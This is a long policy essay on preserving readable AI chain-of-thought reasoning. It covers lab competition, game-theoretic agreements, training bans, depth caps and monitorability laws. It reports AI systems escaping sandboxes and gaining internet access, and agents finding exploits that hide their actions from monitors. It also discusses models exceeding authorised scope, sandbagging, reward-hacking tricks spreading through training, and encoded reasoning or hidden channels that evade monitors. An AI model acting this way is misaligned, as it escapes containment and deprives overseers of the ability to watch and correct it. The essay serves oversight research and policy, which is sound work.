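Customers may want readable reasoning too. A bank or hospital may need to explain an agent's decision to an auditor, and Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. But customers can't pay extra for readable reasoning if the developer hides it. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning as factors, and acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter article about the release, suggested that hiding the reasoning might make o1's strong performance less valuable in some applications.

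Companies had a substantial competitive reason to hide their models' reasoning, because a rival can train a cheaper model on a strong model's reasoning, a practice called distillation. Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* names protection against distillation as one of OpenAI's motives, and notes that OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1. DeepSeek let people see R1's reasoning, even though its own tests of a small model trained to imitate R1 had shown how useful such text can be for training.

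OpenAI later let customers use its models' reasoning without showing it to them. Goedecke, a software engineer, explained that its Responses API keeps the chain of thought on OpenAI's servers, adds it to the conversation when the model needs it, and removes it before replying to the customer's program. He thought it underhanded to promote the API as simply faster and easier, though he did not object to the secrecy itself.

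Hiding a model's reasoning reduces the competitive disadvantage of keeping it readable, because rivals can't learn from the text. But customers also can't notice when the reasoning gets worse. If Astra's reasoning became shorter and less informative, a customer would see a faster answer and perhaps a lower bill. Competition therefore rewards the saving immediately, while most of the benefit of readable reasoning appears inside the company, often only after something has gone wrong.

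### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Companies accepted delay in 2026. On 18 August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

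In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it was confident partly because the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found an exploit agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, although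 they had not verified this.

Anthropic made a similar choice. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about half the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. They probably set progress back by less than 25 days, since some work continued. A constant tax also produces a constant lag, so the formula can convert a delay into an equivalent tax. A 25-day lag is equivalent to a tax of 0.15 if d is four months, or 0.07 if d is eight. The pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI could bear a tax of about that size, but little evidence about whether it would accept a tax of 1, which would cause at least five times as much delay.

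A company can also end a pause when it has fixed the fault, and can explain the pause to investors as a response to a particular incident. The disadvantage of requiring readable reasoning lasts as long as the requirement does. Customers may face it on every task, and the company has to justify it again whenever a rival releases something better. Both of OpenAI's pauses were about containing agents, and it lifted them after improving its security, without making its models' reasoning any easier to read.

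Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision was about the model's behaviour, and reduced monitorability has not stopped a release in the same way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and then GPT-6.2 Astra, despite signs that each was harder to monitor than the model before it.

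OpenAI has also lost some of the people who argued most strongly for readable reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that around the start of October the company dismissed three safety researchers who had been raising concerns about monitorability. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were listed first on the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. Both said the company had objected to their contacts with outside safety organisations. The third, Jasmine Wang, said it had cited her access to an executive's email. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

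In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. But one of the claims Apollo will test is that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's controls would be detectable. If Apollo finds this is no longer true, OpenAI will have to decide whether to delay a model solely to keep its reasoning readable.

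## Commitments between laboratories

OpenAI would find it easier to hold back a model that had become hard to read if Anthropic and Google had to do the same. Several OpenAI researchers asked for such an arrangement in September 2026. Its value depends on how much a developer gains by giving up readable models, and on what the developer and its rivals lose as a result.

### When a joint promise helps

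Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to keep their models legible. If both do, each has a payoff of 0. A laboratory that drops legibility gains g, because its models become cheaper or more capable. It loses m, the value of being able to monitor its own models, and does harm s to the other laboratory. That harm consists of lost customers and the trouble that a badly monitored agent causes for the whole industry, such as hurried regulation after an accident.

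| Who drops legibility | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | g − m | −s |
| Only B | −s | g − m |
| Both | g − m − s | g − m − s |

Whatever B does, dropping legibility changes A's payoff by g − m. A therefore drops it if g is greater than m, and B does the same. Unless g is also greater than m + s, they both end up worse off than if they had kept it. With m = 2 and s = 4:

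| g | Payoff for dropping alone | Payoff for each if both drop | Result without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −5 | Both keep legibility |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | Both drop it, and both lose |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | Both drop it, and both gain |

An agreement improves the result for the laboratories only when g is 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. They don't need one when g is 1 and don't want one when g is 7. The public might still want one when g is 7, because the laboratories' combined gain is 2 and their opaque models could do more damage than that to everyone else. In that case, only a government could stop them.

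Legibility is usually a matter of degree, so all three cases can arise within one design decision. Suppose a laboratory gains 7 from the first doubling of a model's depth by looping, 3 from the second and 1 from the third, and that each doubling loses it 2 in monitoring and harms its rival by 4. Laboratories would double the depth twice if each acted alone, but only once under an agreement. A developer that restrains itself because it values monitoring will therefore still reduce legibility more than is best for the industry as a whole. OpenAI may be an example, if it did loop Astra's layers and then stopped at a modest depth.

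Even an agreement that nobody can enforce may hold if cheating soon comes to light. Suppose a cheat collects g − m each month until its rival finds out, after which both drop legibility for good. Suppose also that the agreement could stop mattering at any time, after T months on average. Cheating doesn't pay as long as the rival finds out within

T × ln(s / (g − m)) months

With the numbers above and a T of 12, the rival has almost 17 months to notice if g is 3, but only about three and a half months if g is 5. Redwood Research has suggested outside reviews of monitorability about every six months, which would be often enough in the first case but not the second.

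In this model, each laboratory's best choice is the same whatever it believes about the other, so the model doesn't fit Pachocki's fear in September that a confused report would start a race into unmonitorability. The fear does fit if g rises once a rival has given up legibility. Suppose g is 1 while the rival's models stay legible and 3 after they don't, because there are then customers to win back. Each laboratory then keeps legibility if it thinks the other is keeping it, and drops it otherwise. A believable statement would be very useful in that situation, even if it bound nobody. Pachocki's post about Astra's depth was such a statement, and it would have been more useful if outsiders could have checked it.

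### What they have said so far

A July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues was the closest the laboratories came to a joint position. Of its 41 authors, 22 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Meta and Amazon had one author each, and xAI and the Chinese developers had none. The authors wrote as individuals and not necessarily for their employers, so the paper did not commit any company to anything.

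Its requests were modest too. It asked developers that released a model with an unmonitorable design to record the decision in the model's safety documentation. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model, or it might accept the loss if process supervision made the model much better aligned. Korbak and colleagues were wary of firm commitments because a promise to protect written reasoning in its current form could rule out a better safety method.

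One reader of the paper by Korbak and colleagues commented that they would not be surprised if models stopped reasoning in readable language within a few years. The reader suggested that commitments might include legitimate ways to revise them, but noted that a promise that is easy to revise has less force. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave that November after moving to OpenAI, said that most policies on the subject involve complicated trade-offs, except for measuring monitorability and using the measurements in decisions about training and release.

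In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) turned these requests into four norms. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, so this came from the companies' own association and not from some of their staff. It recommended that developers

- develop tests of monitorability and publish the results where appropriate;
- avoid training the reasoning to look nice, all else equal;
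- prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, all else equal, until methods for reading a network's internal activity give similar insight;
- treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and designs.

The Forum added that other considerations could override its recommendations. In the terms of the model, a norm that applies when all else is equal applies when g is 0. The Forum's example for the last norm was turning down a change that makes an AI model slightly more capable and its reasoning much harder to read. There g is small and m is large, so a sensible developer would turn the change down anyway. An agreement would help when the gain is big enough to tempt each company but too small to justify what they would all lose, and the brief offers no guidance for that case. The Information reported that OpenAI adopted limited looping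 later that year, which would not clearly have broken any of the four norms.

The Forum's first norm has done better than the others. In a paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Davies and Bearman audited whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose four indicators: how natural the reasoning reads, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much more the monitor detects with the reasoning than without it. No developer reported all four, but each was reported by at least one. That is fairly encouraging, because it means no indicator is too difficult or too secret to publish, and a common standard could begin with existing disclosures.

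The companies could also use a common set of tests for monitorability. OpenAI released the data and code for many of its tests so that other developers could report results on them, and it added scores to its older documentation for models going back to o3. Other developers can't reproduce the full set because some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. They might also hesitate to let OpenAI decide what counts as monitorable, although they could propose different tests.

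OpenAI's own promises are firmer than the Forum's norms, but it is hard to hold the company to them. In the Astra documentation, it promised not to let monitorability fall below a limit, but it did not say what the limit was or which test would measure it, so outsiders can't tell how close any later model comes. Its other promise, that the graders in its training do not see the reasoning, is much more specific. However, OpenAI reports that monitorability fell in Astra without any significant breach of this promise. Hiding the reasoning from graders is easier than keeping monitorability above a limit, but the limit is what would protect readable reasoning.

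Some OpenAI researchers wanted the whole industry to go further. Tomek Korbak wrote that the day a leading laboratory trained a frontier-scale model that nobody could monitor would be among the darkest of the current era, and that he would love the laboratories to commit to never training one. Jasmine Wang asked for a standard against latent reasoning across several laboratories. Micah Carroll thought shared limits were in everyone's interest, because monitoring would soon become a major bottleneck for responsible developers. If he is right, m rises as models get more capable, and a company may come to want legibility out of self-interest. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Wang soon afterwards, though they were two of the people best placed to draft a standard.

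### Promises since the end of September

The laboratories have made joint promises since then, but the published ones do not mention readable reasoning. On 29 September 2026 six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of checks on frontier models: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board.

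In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements for the US committee on foreign investment criticizes the accord's wording. The companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" put the four layers in place, so nobody could show that a company had breached the accord by failing to do so. The word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. That promise may be the most useful part of the accord for keeping reasoning readable, because the companies would need regular meetings to agree on a monitorability standard.

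By early December the companies had added dates to their commitments, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are to monitor alignment in critical areas and keep models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. A program that reads a model's reasoning is one such control, and an auditor could reasonably ask whether it still works. But a company whose model had stopped writing down its reasoning could still comply by relying on other controls.

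There may soon be a second venue. Rubio-Licht (2026), citing CNN, reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. A body that tests models before release could also test their monitorability.

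### How well such promises hold

Anthropic is the clearest case of a laboratory dropping a promise under competition. It had pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, and it removed the pledge in February 2026. Foxxe Labs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*, a news digest, describes the replacement as nonbinding. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had promised to stop without a matching promise from any other laboratory, and it withdrew when its lead was no longer large enough to make up for the lost time.

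Yet Anthropic paused some of its training that August, six months after giving up the pledge, so the wording of its policy was a poor guide to its behaviour. The pause was short, though, and is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a permanent disadvantage to keep its models readable.

OpenAI reported in May that it had accidentally broken its promise not to grade reasoning. Competition had little to do with the breach, except perhaps by leaving less time for checks. OpenAI let outsiders review its evidence that monitorability had not suffered, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis. An agreement among several companies would also need a way to catch accidental breaches, an outside reviewer, and some tolerance for a company that admits a breach.

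How much those reviewers may publish is in dispute. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators working inside the companies should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. Anthropic disputed the description and said evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

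This dispute matters more for readable reasoning than for most safety questions. Whether a design weakens monitoring depends on the architecture and the training method, which are the trade secrets developers guard most closely. An evaluator can test a model for dangerous knowledge without learning how the company built it, but may not be able to judge the model's opaque depth that way.

### What competition law allows

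On 18 September, six days after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026), they allege that the companies formed an illegal pact, largely through the other three companies' leaders publicly replying to the essay the day it was published. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition.

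The complaint's allegations are unproven, and a court may well find that agreeing with an essay does not create a contract. But an actual agreement to avoid looped models would give the plaintiffs a stronger case. If looping makes models cheaper to run, subscribers could argue that the companies had agreed to keep costs up. Safety is hard to use as a defence in American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Courts are generally more lenient towards technical standards than towards deals on price or output, so a common test of monitorability would carry much less legal risk for the companies than a joint limit on design.

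ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026) reports that even these plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Amodei had suggested such an exemption in his essay, "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before beginning.

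Redwood Research made a proposal that month that companies could follow without any agreement with their rivals. Each company would publish its own policy on designs that could allow much more latent reasoning, explaining how it identifies such designs, what evidence would show that one is harmless, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Ideally, it would also disclose roughly what share of its research computing and staff goes into them. Each company would then learn enough to stop fearing that the others had secretly adopted such designs.

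That would be enough if companies want to keep their models legible as long as others do, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by dropping legibility even when it trusts the rest to keep it. In that case, a useful promise has to be conditional, with each company committing to stay under a limit while its rivals do. A lawyer might see such a promise as an offer of a deal, and the companies would probably want a waiver before publishing one.

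### Is written reasoning worth organising around?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks such efforts are misguided. After the news about Astra, he wrote that written reasoning was always going to be too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop for safety. He thought the work on protecting it had been worthwhile, but that any strategy requiring people to be able to read it was doomed. He could hardly imagine a worse approach than "coordinating everyone around a technique this brittle".

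Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is useful and has no long-term replacement. Achiam replied that the technique had been an unsound basis for safety from the start. Shavit disagreed and cited research, much of it from OpenAI, on measuring how far the technique can be trusted.

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models at Google DeepMind, rejected the view that readable reasoning doesn't matter because his field will provide a substitute. He called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and said that losing it would be a major tragedy. He was not very worried by a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth, but feared a gradual move to many more loops. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that within a year, monitors that read a network's internal activity would work better than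 monitors that read its words. Ryan Greenblatt doubted this, and added that it could happen simply because the words had lost almost all their value.

Achiam and his critics disagree partly about m, the value a developer gets from monitoring its models through their reasoning. If m will soon be close to zero whatever anyone does, companies that use their limited willingness to cooperate to protect it will have wasted that willingness, and may also feel safer than they are. Astra's results are some evidence for that view. Achiam's objection is persuasive against relying on written reasoning, as OpenAI largely does, but much weaker against a promise not to destroy it. Companies give up little by making that promise while looping offers only modest gains, and they remain free to develop something better. Korbak and colleagues had already recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety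 work.

An agreement could also allow for the possibility that Achiam is right. The Forum prefers designs that reason in writing only until other methods give as much insight. A firmer commitment could keep that condition and limit how much misbehaviour a monitor may miss, whatever the monitor reads. Companies could then abandon the chain of thought once they had shown that another method worked as well.

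### Could it have come earlier?

AI companies were already making joint commitments in 2023, when the Biden administration secured voluntary safety commitments from developers and the Frontier Model Forum was founded. But nobody had drafted a commitment on legibility for them to sign. The people who wanted one were mostly outside the leading laboratories, and Christiano, one of the best known of them, doubted that a ban on reinforcement learning would hold.

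Pachocki writes that in mid-2023 the first results of a research project called RLSlow convinced his team at OpenAI that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. The other laboratories didn't know this. If OpenAI had promised to stay with designed agents, it would have given up what it privately expected to be its next great advance. Going ahead would hardly have weakened its monitoring, because the new models still wrote out their reasoning. For OpenAI, g was therefore probably above m + s, and goodwill would not have produced an agreement that it expected to lose by.

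| Date | Advocates | Evidence | Shared definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Philosophers, forum writers and a few safety researchers | Early signs that written reasoning can omit what swayed an answer | None |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI, for its own models | o1's gains from a long chain of thought, and a plausible argument against grading it | None |
| July 2025 | 41 authors, 22 of them at the three leading laboratories | Baker and colleagues' experiments on grading the reasoning | Proposed, not agreed |
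| January 2026 | The companies' own association | OpenAI's 13 evaluations, from December 2025 | A measure of monitorability, with the data for other developers still to come |

By late 2024 a narrower promise about grading the reasoning was possible but unlikely. OpenAI already had its rule against putting pressure on the reasoning, and it had released the first leading model to which such a rule applied. It could have invited Anthropic and Google to adopt the rule before they built training systems that ignored it. But the experiments that showed the danger came out in March 2025, so OpenAI would have had to persuade them by argument alone. A joint rule on model design would have been premature, because there was no obvious design to forbid. The two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite for latent reasoning date from December 2024 and February 2025, and both concerned methods that no leading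 model used.

Conditions were better between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026. Commitments had well-placed advocates and experiments to support them. OpenAI supplied a way to measure what a monitor can catch, and towards the end of the period there was also an agreed way to count how much a model computes between words. The best models were still fairly readable, so a company would have given up almost nothing at the time it made a promise. A ceiling of twice GPT-4's depth would not have restricted Astra, if Pachocki's figure is right, but it would have applied to the later models that Greenblatt and Nanda were worried about.

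## Rules on how models may be trained

Governments can impose rules that companies wouldn't adopt voluntarily, and a company that obeys a law doesn't need a waiver from competition law. But the rules have to be specific enough for an inspector to apply. A government could ban a training method, limit how much a model may compute between written tokens, or set a minimum score for how well a monitor can follow the model.

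### Forbidding a way of training

A ban on outcome training of agents would come closest to what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wanted. Like Cotton-Barratt's norm, it would clearly have covered OpenAI's deep research but perhaps not DeepSeek's R1-Zero, so the law would have to define "agent".

A developer could obey such a ban without changing much. It could have a model attempt each task many times, keep the attempts that succeeded, and train the model to imitate them. Nothing in that process looks like reinforcement learning. Suppose honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and 1% of attempts use a trick that always passes the test. Among the successes, the trick's share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or 4.8%. If the model copies its training data exactly and its honest skill stays the same, the trick spreads with each round:

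| Rounds of imitation | Attempts that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 86% |

To close this gap, the law would have to ban all selection by results, including ordinary quality control such as dropping a test version that customers disliked.

Developers could also train on text from somebody else's outcome-trained model, much as DeepSeek taught small models to imitate its own R1. An inspector couldn't tell from the finished weights where a skill came from, and so would have to trace the origin of all the training data, including data from contractors. A developer that obeyed the ban would also give up a lot of capability, given how far ahead outcome-trained models were by 2025. No leading developer could accept that for long unless every rival did too.

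A ban on rewarding the reasoning text would put developers at far less of a disadvantage. It would have stopped Baker and colleagues from punishing a model for writing about cheating. But it would also have forbidden DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language, which made R1's reasoning easier to read, and the training that Anwar and colleagues used to repair damaged reasoning. Legislators could exempt rewards that improve readability, but a developer might then penalise "unclear" reasoning with a grader that mostly marks down admissions of cheating.

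Even without exemptions, a developer could grade only the answers, knowing that habits learned there spread to the reasoning. The developer would have more to grade if the model did some of its thinking in the answer.

An inspector would need to see what the graders received during training. Davies and Bearman think outsiders often cannot verify this kind of pressure, and that developers are unlikely to disclose it because doing so would reveal how they train. The inspector would therefore have to work inside the company. The law would also have to deal with accidents such as Anthropic's, which exposed its models' reasoning to the graders. Outsiders learned of that accident through disclosure, which heavy fines for honest mistakes would discourage.

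The ban's main weakness is that it might not preserve much legibility. OpenAI reports no significant breach of its own version of the ban in training GPT-6 Astra, but Astra still became harder to monitor.

A law could also require a training method. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* mentions paraphrasing a model's reasoning back to it during training. If the model had given "glean disclaim disclaim" a private meaning, a paraphrase would probably lose that meaning, so the model could not learn to depend on the phrase. An inspector could confirm from the training code that the step was included, but nobody has measured how much performance a frontier model would lose.

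### Capping the depth

A cap on opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do without writing something readable, is easier to define. What it forbids depends on the number:

| Cap | What it would forbid |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's depth | Any deeper model, including ordinary ones with more layers, and Astra if it is deeper at all |
| Twice GPT-4's depth | Nothing OpenAI has described so far, but possibly its successors |
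| 100,000 operations in sequence | A stack as deep as GPT-3's that loops more than about 250 times |

The lowest cap would restrict ordinary scaling as well as looping, while the highest, which uses Fabien Roger's figure, would allow far more unwritten reasoning than any known frontier model performs.

Developers could get around a cap on depth by letting agents share internal states. Redwood Research warns that some ways of doing this would give agents a hidden channel while barely raising the measured depth, so the law would have to cover communication between models too. Developers could also comply while their agents write garbled text, which still counts as readable under the definition from Sheffield and colleagues, so a cap needs a readability check as well.

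Secrecy about model designs makes inspection difficult. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give staff of the evaluator METR "employee-like access", but told its employees not to share model architectures with them. OpenAI had suspected the three researchers it dismissed of leaking information about its designs to an outside safety researcher. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has also said it would generally seek to share design details with evaluators if they were highly relevant to a risk assessment. A law could require companies to share such details and punish inspectors who leaked them.

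Redwood Research also suggests a check that doesn't require access to a model's design. An evaluator would measure how well the model performs without writing out its reasoning, then compare its gain over earlier models on this measure with its gain in overall ability. If performance without written reasoning had risen much faster than the past trend predicts, the inspector would have grounds to ask for more information. Astra would probably have triggered a request, because it improved greatly at mathematics without written reasoning. The evaluator would need access to Astra with its reasoning switched off, which OpenAI does not sell.

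A cap at twice GPT-4's depth would put almost no burden on developers now, but the burden could be heavy later if looping saves as much at the frontier as it does in small models. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a forum post about latent reasoning, says that developers may not find deep recurrence attractive in large models because it trades depth against speed, but that in the limit reasoning in internal states is strictly more powerful than reasoning in words. A legislature would therefore meet the least resistance if it set the cap before anyone knew how heavy the burden would be.

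### Setting a minimum score

A rule on results, such as a minimum score on Guan and colleagues' scale, would let the developer choose the method. If the minimum had been GPT-5.6 Sol's score, Astra would probably have failed unless OpenAI made it think for longer, but OpenAI would have been free to look for a cheaper fix.

The hard part is setting the minimum score. If it were 0.6, a monitor that clears every innocent case and catches 65% of the bad ones would pass with a score of 0.65, although it misses 350 of every 1,000 bad cases. An average over many tests can also hide a serious failure. If a model scores 0.8 in 23 of OpenAI's 24 test environments and 0.25 in the other, which is no better than chance, its average is still 0.78. Astra's losses at matched lengths were in just two tests, so the law would need a minimum for each test. It would also need a rule for models that misbehave too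 rarely to give a reliable score.

Such metrics can't detect encoded reasoning, according to a comment by a researcher who wrote *A concrete roadmap towards safety cases*, a proposal for using a model's written reasoning to argue that it is safe. A model that hid its real thinking in innocent-looking prose could be rated monitorable. The researcher adds that a low score doesn't always mean danger, because a model that invents reasons for its answers may score badly but still have to write out any plan serious enough to cause a catastrophe.

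Davies and Bearman describe a test that would help detect encoded reasoning. The inspector rewords the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, then checks whether the model's performance drops. If it does, the model was relying on something in the exact wording that a reader couldn't see. They also ask developers to report important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they run in production, because test results from a strong monitor prove little about how well a weaker one will work.

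Developers could still choose easy conditions. Redwood Research lists four levels of difficulty for an evaluation in which a model tries to do something harmful without its monitor noticing:

1. The tester simply asks the model to avoid the monitor.
2. The tester searches for the prompt that works best.
3. The tester trains the model a little to be better at hiding, partly in case it is deliberately doing badly.
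4. The tester trains it heavily.

A law that didn't name the level would encourage companies to use the easiest one. At the harder levels, an inspector would need the raw reasoning, private test questions and permission to train a copy of the model. Ordinary customers get far less access. For example, Google's programming interface for its Vertex AI service returns only a cryptographic signature, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to verify how companies run their models.

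A law could combine a cap with a score, and let a company exceed the cap if it showed that its model was still monitorable. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who helped write the 2025 paper on monitorability, proposed something like this. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, developers would have to demonstrate that any move away from written reasoning did not make their models harder to monitor. The evidence would then have to come from the developer, which is the party with access to it.

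In the discussion under *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant argued that a company blocked by such a rule could always get unblocked by improving its monitoring or undoing the change that caused the trouble. Another was pessimistic, expecting every decision about whether the monitoring had improved enough to be a huge fight, strongly biased towards deployment. Undoing the change might also mean repeating an expensive training run. If an exemption is available, a company with a finished model will press for it, so the regulator would need to decide before the main training run, when stopping is cheap.

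### Matching the rule to the tax

The fullest attempt to match policies to costs is the 2025 report by Delaney and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They worried mainly about new architectures that might match existing models more cheaply while abandoning written reasoning. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by one of them, spells out the three routes that they match to the size of the monitorability tax:

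| Route | When it fits | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The tax is fairly low | Companies agree to keep written reasoning monitorable |
| Domestic policy | Companies won't bear the tax on their own | A state or federal law on all sufficiently advanced models, or government purchases limited to models above some level of monitorability |
| International agreement | Governments fear that research will move abroad or that their own industry will fall behind | A pact that the United States and China both see as in their interest |

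Government purchasing is the mildest domestic option because it forbids nothing. It also adds a customer who pays for readable reasoning, which competition had failed to provide. Its effect depends on how much of a developer's revenue comes from government. A company could also keep a monitorable version for officials while selling a cheaper one to everyone else.

Delaney and colleagues also sketch ways to verify compliance with each type of agreement, and make three recommendations that they think are worthwhile whatever the size of the tax. Developers should improve their monitorability tests and publish the results with each model. Governments should build the means of verification before they need them. Outside researchers should work on monitoring and controlling the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to preserve current architectures fail.

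The audit by Davies and Bearman found that developers have partly followed the first recommendation. The UK AI Security Institute's hurried tests of Astra are a small example of the second. A government that wanted to enforce a minimum score in 2026 would have had trouble measuring the score.

In a post, the co-author raises two doubts about the whole project. The first is that reinforcement learning on its own might make monitoring unworkable, given that OpenAI and Apollo Research published examples of hard-to-decipher reasoning by o3 while the report was being finished. A rule on architecture would not prevent that. The second doubt is that a rule might backfire if it collapsed after a few years and companies rushed into the designs it had forbidden.

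A law could reduce the backfire risk by raising its cap on a published schedule. Suppose free use of loops is worth 3.3 doublings of effective compute, the high estimate, and effective compute doubles every four months. Removing the cap at once would then release about 13 months of progress. Raising it in four steps of equal value would release a little over three months each time, and inspectors could test monitorability before each step. The schedule would work only if lawmakers kept to it under pressure from the companies.

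### What existing laws require

On 29 September 2024, 17 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, the first serious attempt at an American law on frontier models. The bill would have required developers of the models that were most expensive to train to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. It did not restrict how developers rewarded their models or require that anyone be able to follow a model's reasoning. But if Newsom had signed it, auditors would have been at work when Astra appeared, and the legislature could have added monitorability to what they checked.

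A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, release information about each new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state. Those incidents include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. This requirement comes close to addressing legibility, but a developer can report only the deception it notices, and it will notice less if it can't read the model's reasoning.

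New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois's SB 315 deals with outside audits. None of the three laws limits a training method or requires a particular level of legibility. Audits would be most useful where a company has made a promise precise enough to check. An auditor could not test OpenAI's limit on falling monitorability, for example, because OpenAI has not defined it.

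The European Union requires more documentation. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record their training methods, main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, and to give this record on request to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. The Act doesn't forbid any of the methods. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning, but only as one example of a safety measure a company might choose.

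According to The Next Web, signatories, including OpenAI, must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. Each report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. These samples reveal little about a model's reasoning unless the developer includes it. They could also miss a problem entirely. If 8% of the records showed a problem, five samples would include at least one of those records only 34% of the time.

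The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is silent on training methods too.

### Proposals since Astra

The proposal closest to a minimum score came from Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, a week after Astra's release. TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI* reports that his letter of 10 September asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to explain the risk standards behind the decision to release Astra. Van Hollen wrote that OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it couldn't show that they were monitorable enough to be safe. He didn't specify how monitorable they had to be, and his letter wasn't legally binding, but he put the burden of proof on the developer, as Shah and Dragan would.

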